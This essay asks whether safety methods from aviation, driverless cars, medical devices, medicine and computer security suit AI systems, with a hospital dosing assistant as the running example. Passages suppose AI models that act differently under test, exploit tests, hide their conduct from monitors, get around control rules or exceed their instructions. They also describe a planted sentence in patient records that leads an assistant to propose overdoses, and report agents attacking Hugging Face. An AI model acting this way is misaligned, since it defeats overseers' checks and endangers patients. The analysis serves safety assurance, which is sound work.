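The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, belongs with codes of ethics. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of these measures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)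 quotes the accord as saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". An engineer's code instead makes individuals responsible, and a professional society can expel them. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps might one day become law, but for now a company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment.

None of these measures licenses the people who build AI, and neither do the main proposals for going further. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to hold a licence to develop the most advanced models. This would resemble the permit for a nuclear plant more than an engineer's licence. OpenAI now wants binding national rules, as Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company wants Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reports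 from the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and it also supports both California bills. The duties would again fall on companies and their assessors.

The hospital could introduce one of the four things without waiting for a legislature. Its board could name a person to sign the safety case for each version of the model, and forbid staff to use a version until that person had signed. The signer would need enough time to check the evidence and the right to take disagreements to the board. But, as with OpenAI's vetoes, the arrangement would last only as long as the board wanted.

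## Whether the engineering model fits AI

A hospital board that names one person to sign for each version of its assistant is copying structural engineers. If the hospital also traces its requirements, looks for hazards and writes a safety case, it is copying aviation, nuclear power and several other industries. The reasoning behind this copying goes roughly as follows:

1. The older disciplines used these methods and professional norms to make dangerous technology dependable.
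2. The methods worked under certain conditions.
3. AI systems meet those conditions, or engineers can adapt the methods where they don't.
4. So the older disciplines are a useful model for AI.

Six conditions seem to have mattered most, and boilers met all of them. A boiler had a stated function, which was to make steam at a given pressure. Engineers could examine its plates, seams and valves separately, and they knew the main ways each could fail. Owners used boilers in much the same way for decades. Explosions killed people, but the industry survived and could learn from them. An inspector or a court could find the company that had built the boiler.

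History supports the first two steps, with reservations. Boilers became safer partly because manufacturers switched to better steel, so the methods explain only part of the improvement. Engineers have also sometimes succeeded without one of the conditions. The designers of nuclear plants, for example, could not plan to learn from repeated meltdowns. The conditions made the methods work better, but not all of them were necessary. Whether AI meets the conditions is easier to judge from experience than in the abstract, and three industries have already tried to fit learned components into their existing rules.

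### Aviation

*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that developers of conventional aircraft software have to trace everything the software does to a documented and tested requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities in September that such tracing may not fully work for learned behaviour. Engineers normally break down a requirement for the aircraft into requirements for each part, but a trained model has no parts small enough to write requirements for.

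EASA's substitute is called learning assurance. The developer declares the conditions in which the system will operate, then provides evidence of how it chose and labelled the training data, whether the data represent those conditions, and how the model performs on new or disturbed inputs. The amount of evidence required depends on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its results. By that standard, a hospital whose pharmacists work out every dose themselves could accept less evidence about its assistant than one whose pharmacists only glance at the screen.

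The European rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal, for systems that assist or cooperate with people, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

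The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may "adapt in a manner that degrades performance". If the model is fixed, the tests done before approval still apply to it in service. However, the National Academies conclude that a system must adapt continually in an open world, where new kinds of object keep appearing. Developers can keep the model fixed in flight and still adapt it by collecting the new cases, retraining the model on the ground and submitting the result as a new version, but aircraft then fly with a known weakness until the regulator approves the correction.

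PilotEye, which uses cameras to spot other aircraft, has been the leading candidate for approval. AIN (2025) reports that its developer, Daedalean, was working with both agencies to certify it at design assurance level C, the middle of five levels. For airliners, regulators expect failures of the corresponding severity less than once in 100,000 flying hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, engineers could support that rate with 300,000 failure-free hours. For catastrophic failures they would need 3 billion, ten thousand times as many, so developers have sensibly started with a system whose failure would be less severe.

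In October 2025 AOPA, an American association of pilots and aircraft owners, reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that an EASA manager thought a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September paper lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved system. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* reports that the FAA has authorised Aperture, a video system whose maker advertises its machine learning. This is weak evidence of a precedent, because a product can combine learned and ordinary software, and the authorisation doesn't show that the FAA assessed the learned part. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American report from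 June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology confidently.

Aviation has protected its standards mainly by delaying the use of AI. Regulators have shown that they can specify the evidence they want for a narrow learned component, but they don't have a long service record from which to judge whether that evidence is enough.

### Road vehicles

Driverless taxis already carry passengers, so they have a service record. Their makers can follow several standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, as when a working camera and a correctly running model fail to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components, and UL 4600 requires a safety case that the company keeps up to date. None sets a maximum crash rate. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and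 no federal agency has to approve an automated driver before it goes into use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets the goal that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The best-known crash figures come from a 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and other researchers at Waymo. It covered 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a person at the wheel, up to January of that year. The researchers compared the cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, using police records and adjusting for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

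The company stood to benefit from that result. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which outsiders settle. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, while human drivers would have led to about 26. A comparison with only recent human-driven models gave nearly the same result, so older cars and technology explain little of the difference.

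These figures don't yet show whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. At that rate, fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles, and a company would need nearly 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower rate. Some targets are far too strict to verify with road tests. A software architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues aims for one failure in 100 million hours in driver-assistance systems. By the 3 ÷ n rule, verifying that would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 9 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, about 160 times the distance in the larger Waymo study.

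A good average can also hide a particular fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Several of these violations happened after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them, and the company then issued a recall to correct it. The cars' low injury rate did not reveal this fault, and the failed update shows why engineers have to test a repair as carefully as the original software.

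The record of Cruise, another driverless taxi company, shows that indirect measures such as disengagements can miss serious failures. Pan and colleagues found a clear fall in Cruise's rate of disengagements up to November 2019, but they warn against pooling disengagements with crashes. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped and misjudged the kind of collision. It then pulled over to the side of the road, which is sensible after a minor collision, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the taxi business.

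The same researchers describe an experiment that bears on whether engineers can study the parts of such a car separately. Fenglian Pan and her collaborators injected errors into three parts of a simulated car's perception system, two that detected objects and one that worked out the car's position. They then modelled the errors like this:

error rate of a part = its own rate + errors set off by other parts

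The model fitted the results better than models that treated the parts as independent. Suppose the positioning software makes two errors an hour by itself, and the detectors make ten, three of which cause a positioning error. The car then makes five positioning errors an hour, but engineers who test the positioning software alone will find only two. Engineers can still divide a car into parts for design, as long as they measure failures in the assembled system.

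Waymo's record is the strongest evidence so far that a system with learned components can be dependable in an uncontrolled environment. The company chose to restore several of the older conditions. Its cars do one job in areas the company selects, Waymo can withdraw the whole fleet, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible.

### Medical devices

A medical device that learns from new data can come to differ from the version a regulator approved. Since December 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes along with the device. In guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

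For the dosing assistant, such a plan might allow the supplier to retrain the model on new records from adults, as long as the error rate does not rise on any of the six wards. Extending the assistant to children would change its intended use and require a new application. The regulator now lets the device change, but requires that someone know in advance how it will change. Retraining on more of the same kind of data meets that requirement. Switching to a different underlying language model probably would not, because its supplier couldn't list what would change.

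Evidence on how AI devices perform after authorisation is incomplete. Researchers writing in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 matched the FDA's list of 950 AI devices with its recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are similar to an existing product, which often doesn't require a new trial in patients. But a recall may only mean a software correction, and nobody recorded how often doctors used each device, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these counts.

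A program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows how much performance can change in a new hospital. It was widely used without FDA review. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The National Academies describe a general problem in which developers train a system at a university hospital and it is then used on a different mix of patients. Learning methods also tend to make more errors on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones, so a system makes more errors where the cases that were rare in training are common.

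The results can also be good. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening in which an AI program helped decide how many radiologists should read it. In the AI group, 29% more cancers were detected and radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. The trial measured how well the program and the doctors worked together, which is what a hospital needs to know, but few AI devices have evidence of this quality.

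### Materials that nobody designed

All three industries work with systems that have one main job. A general-purpose agent, which may both write software and negotiate contracts, is much less like a boiler than those systems are. Pan and colleagues think reliability engineers can keep their methods if they reinterpret some terms. A repair might mean retraining, and engineers might count failures per hour of work or per use of a tool instead of per mile. Critics of the engineering model doubt that this is enough.

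People can depend on a wooden roof even though nobody designed the wood. This is a good reply to the objection that engineers design a bridge but developers only train an AI model, so nobody chose the features that make the model work. Sawmills bend boards to measure their stiffness, which is a fair guide to their strength, and sort them into grades. Engineers then base their calculations on a strength that about 95% of the boards in a grade exceed, rather than on the average, and add a margin for safety.

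But a beam has to do only one thing, and graders can predict its strength from its stiffness. The objection is right that AI developers have nothing like the graders' machine, but its claim that training rules out dependability is wrong.

The other objection about the nature of these models is that their uses are open-ended. Supporters can reply that manufacturers of electric motors and computer chips can't foresee every use either, so they publish a data sheet with tested limits, and the company that builds a lift or a pump takes responsibility for the rest. A model's developer could similarly list its version, known faults and test results, and leave a hospital that uses the model to write the safety case for its own assistant.

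This works as long as someone builds a particular system around the model, but an agent that takes any request directly from the public has no such builder. Its developer can still limit what the agent can do, and Pan and colleagues suggest restricting its authority as if it were an "untrusted service account", a program's login with as few permissions as possible. Some harm will still occur, because a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. Pan and colleagues want a monitor to look for such sequences, which is much harder than blocking a forbidden command.

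### New versions and misleading tests

A bridge stays the same for decades, while developers may replace a model within weeks. The hospital has a better answer to this than it might seem. Its pharmacists have already worked out the dose for 300,000 patients, and a new model can process those records in about eight hours. Ordinary software can compare each proposal with the pharmacist's figure, so people only have to examine the differences. If 1% of the proposals differ and each takes two minutes to check, that is 100 hours of work. (These figures are illustrative.)

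When the hospital replays old records, it has to cut off each one just before the doctor ordered the drug, or the model could read the answer. The supplier must not have trained the model on them. The hospital also won't learn from the replay how pharmacists will react to the new model's mistakes, or how the model will handle next year's drugs, so it still needs a live trial, though perhaps a shorter one.

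The method works much less well for an agent that takes many steps. If a new version sends a different email at the second step, nobody knows what reply it would have received, and the rest of the old record no longer applies. Engineers would have to simulate the agent's surroundings or watch it at work. Pan and colleagues would treat every update as a repair that needs a version number, independent tests, and a comparison of failures before and after. They would apply the same rule to systems that improve themselves, and have a person confirm important changes. They point out that a higher test score may mean only that the system has found a way to exploit the test.

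That leads to the objection that a model may behave differently when people test it. Engineers have met this problem before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat laboratory emissions tests by detecting them and cutting pollution while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road, and in 2015 American authorities said some cars had emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators later added road tests to the laboratory ones.

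Developers can copy this remedy by relying more on unannounced checks and on records from ordinary use, such as the hospital's comparisons. This works well for frequent mistakes. Volkswagen's cars polluted on every trip, so a few journeys were enough to catch them, but a model that misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity could look safe in real use for years. Investigators could also find the instructions that Volkswagen's engineers had written, whereas nobody writes the part of a model that recognises a test. Evidence from inside the model may eventually be enough to rule out such misbehaviour, but it isn't yet.

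### Learning without a disaster

The last objection is the most serious. Engineers learned about boilers from explosions, but a sufficiently powerful AI system might do so much damage the first time it failed that this way of learning would be unacceptable.

Supporters can reply that engineers also learn from small failures. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. The industry had not passed the warning from Davis-Besse on to the people who needed it.

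Dietterich would judge a safety programme partly by how many anomalies and near misses it detects. He thinks government regulators and even elected officials share responsibility for a system's safety with the organisations that build and run it. Budget cuts and staff reductions push a system towards the limits of safe operation, and somebody has to notice and counteract that pressure. OpenAI's agents showed unexpected behaviour in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July, so AI developers have already had an experience like the nuclear industry's.

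Near misses are useful only if small failures resemble the large ones that follow. They probably do for a wrong dose, a software fault or an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a model that could conceal what it was doing might produce no visible near misses until it caused serious harm. Developers would then have to rely on containment and on evidence from weaker models, which may not apply to stronger ones. No older discipline has a proven method for this case. The nuclear industry comes closest, but it had the advantage of knowing the physics of its reactors.

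### Medicine and computer security as models

If engineering fits general-purpose AI imperfectly, clinical medicine might be a better guide, because doctors rely on some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. A drug company tests a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds and later thousands of patients, and watches for side effects after the drug is on sale. Trials measure the effect on people in ordinary conditions, so they are good at finding problems that an engineer might overlook, such as pharmacists who stop making their own checks because they trust what the screen shows.

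Medicine is weaker at detecting rare harms. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, the 3 ÷ n rule excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials are also slow, and an AI company might replace its model many times before a two-year trial ended. Unlike a drug, an AI system might also get around the rules meant to control it.

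Computer security assumes that somebody will look for inputs that make a system fail. A reliability engineer can accept a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because random failures stay rare. But an attacker who discovers a sentence that makes a medical AI assistant propose a tenfold overdose can put it in every patient record they can reach, and the assistant will then fail for close to 100% of those patients. Learned systems are vulnerable to such attacks. The National Academies report that on one well-established test, image-recognition models have not exceeded 70% accuracy by much when someone alters the images to mislead them.

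Security specialists expect parts of a system to fail or turn hostile. They give each program as few permissions as possible, hire people to attack their own systems, and prepare to isolate any part that goes wrong. These practices suit AI agents that read documents written by strangers, and they don't require anyone to predict how an agent will misbehave. They also suit a field in which products change every few weeks.

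But an assistant with perfect security can still propose a fatal dose for a patient with failing kidneys, because security controls limit what a program can do and seldom check whether its answer is right. Security specialists also usually repair a weakness by changing a few lines of code, which nobody can do to a trained model. They also update quickly, which can be dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines. Regulators would have required more testing before letting an aircraft manufacturer change so many machines at once.

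The three models are useful for different questions, so an organisation doesn't have to choose just one. Bosch and colleagues identified four ways of establishing trust, of which the statistical one resembles medicine and containment resembles security. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation's methods should fit the amount of authority it gives to AI. For the hospital, engineering is the best guide to connecting the AI model with the records and the dose limits. Medicine is the best guide to finding out whether patients do better, and security is the best guide to deciding what the assistant may access.

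### Which methods transfer

Each of the six conditions leaves some methods usable as they are, some that need changing, and some that fail:

| Condition | Methods that transfer | Methods that need change | Methods that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated function | Tracing requirements to tests, for a system with one job | Requirements for the model, which become requirements for its data, training and permissions | A complete specification for an agent that accepts any request |
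| Separable parts | Testing the ordinary software around the model | Component tests, which need tests of the assembled system to back them up | Multiplying the failure rates of models that may share mistakes |
| Known ways of failing | Fixed limits and simple guards against listed hazards | Hazard analysis, which has to continue after release and include attackers | A factor of safety for the model itself |
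| Stable use | Keeping one version and retesting after every change | Approval of planned changes, and replay of old cases on a new model | Carrying over an old model's service record to its replacement |
| Tolerable early accidents | Gradual release, where failures are small and people notice them quickly | Accident investigation, which has to begin with near misses | Trial and error, where one failure could be catastrophic |
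| Accountable designer | A named signer for a narrow safety case | Responsibility, which the model's developer and the system's builder have to divide between them | A signature on the claim that a model is safe for any use |

The dosing assistant can rely mainly on methods from the first two columns. A company that sells a general-purpose agent can often avoid the last column by selling something narrower, with fewer permissions and a stated job. Narrowing the product doesn't help with dangers that arise while the company is training or testing a model, because it doesn't have a product yet.
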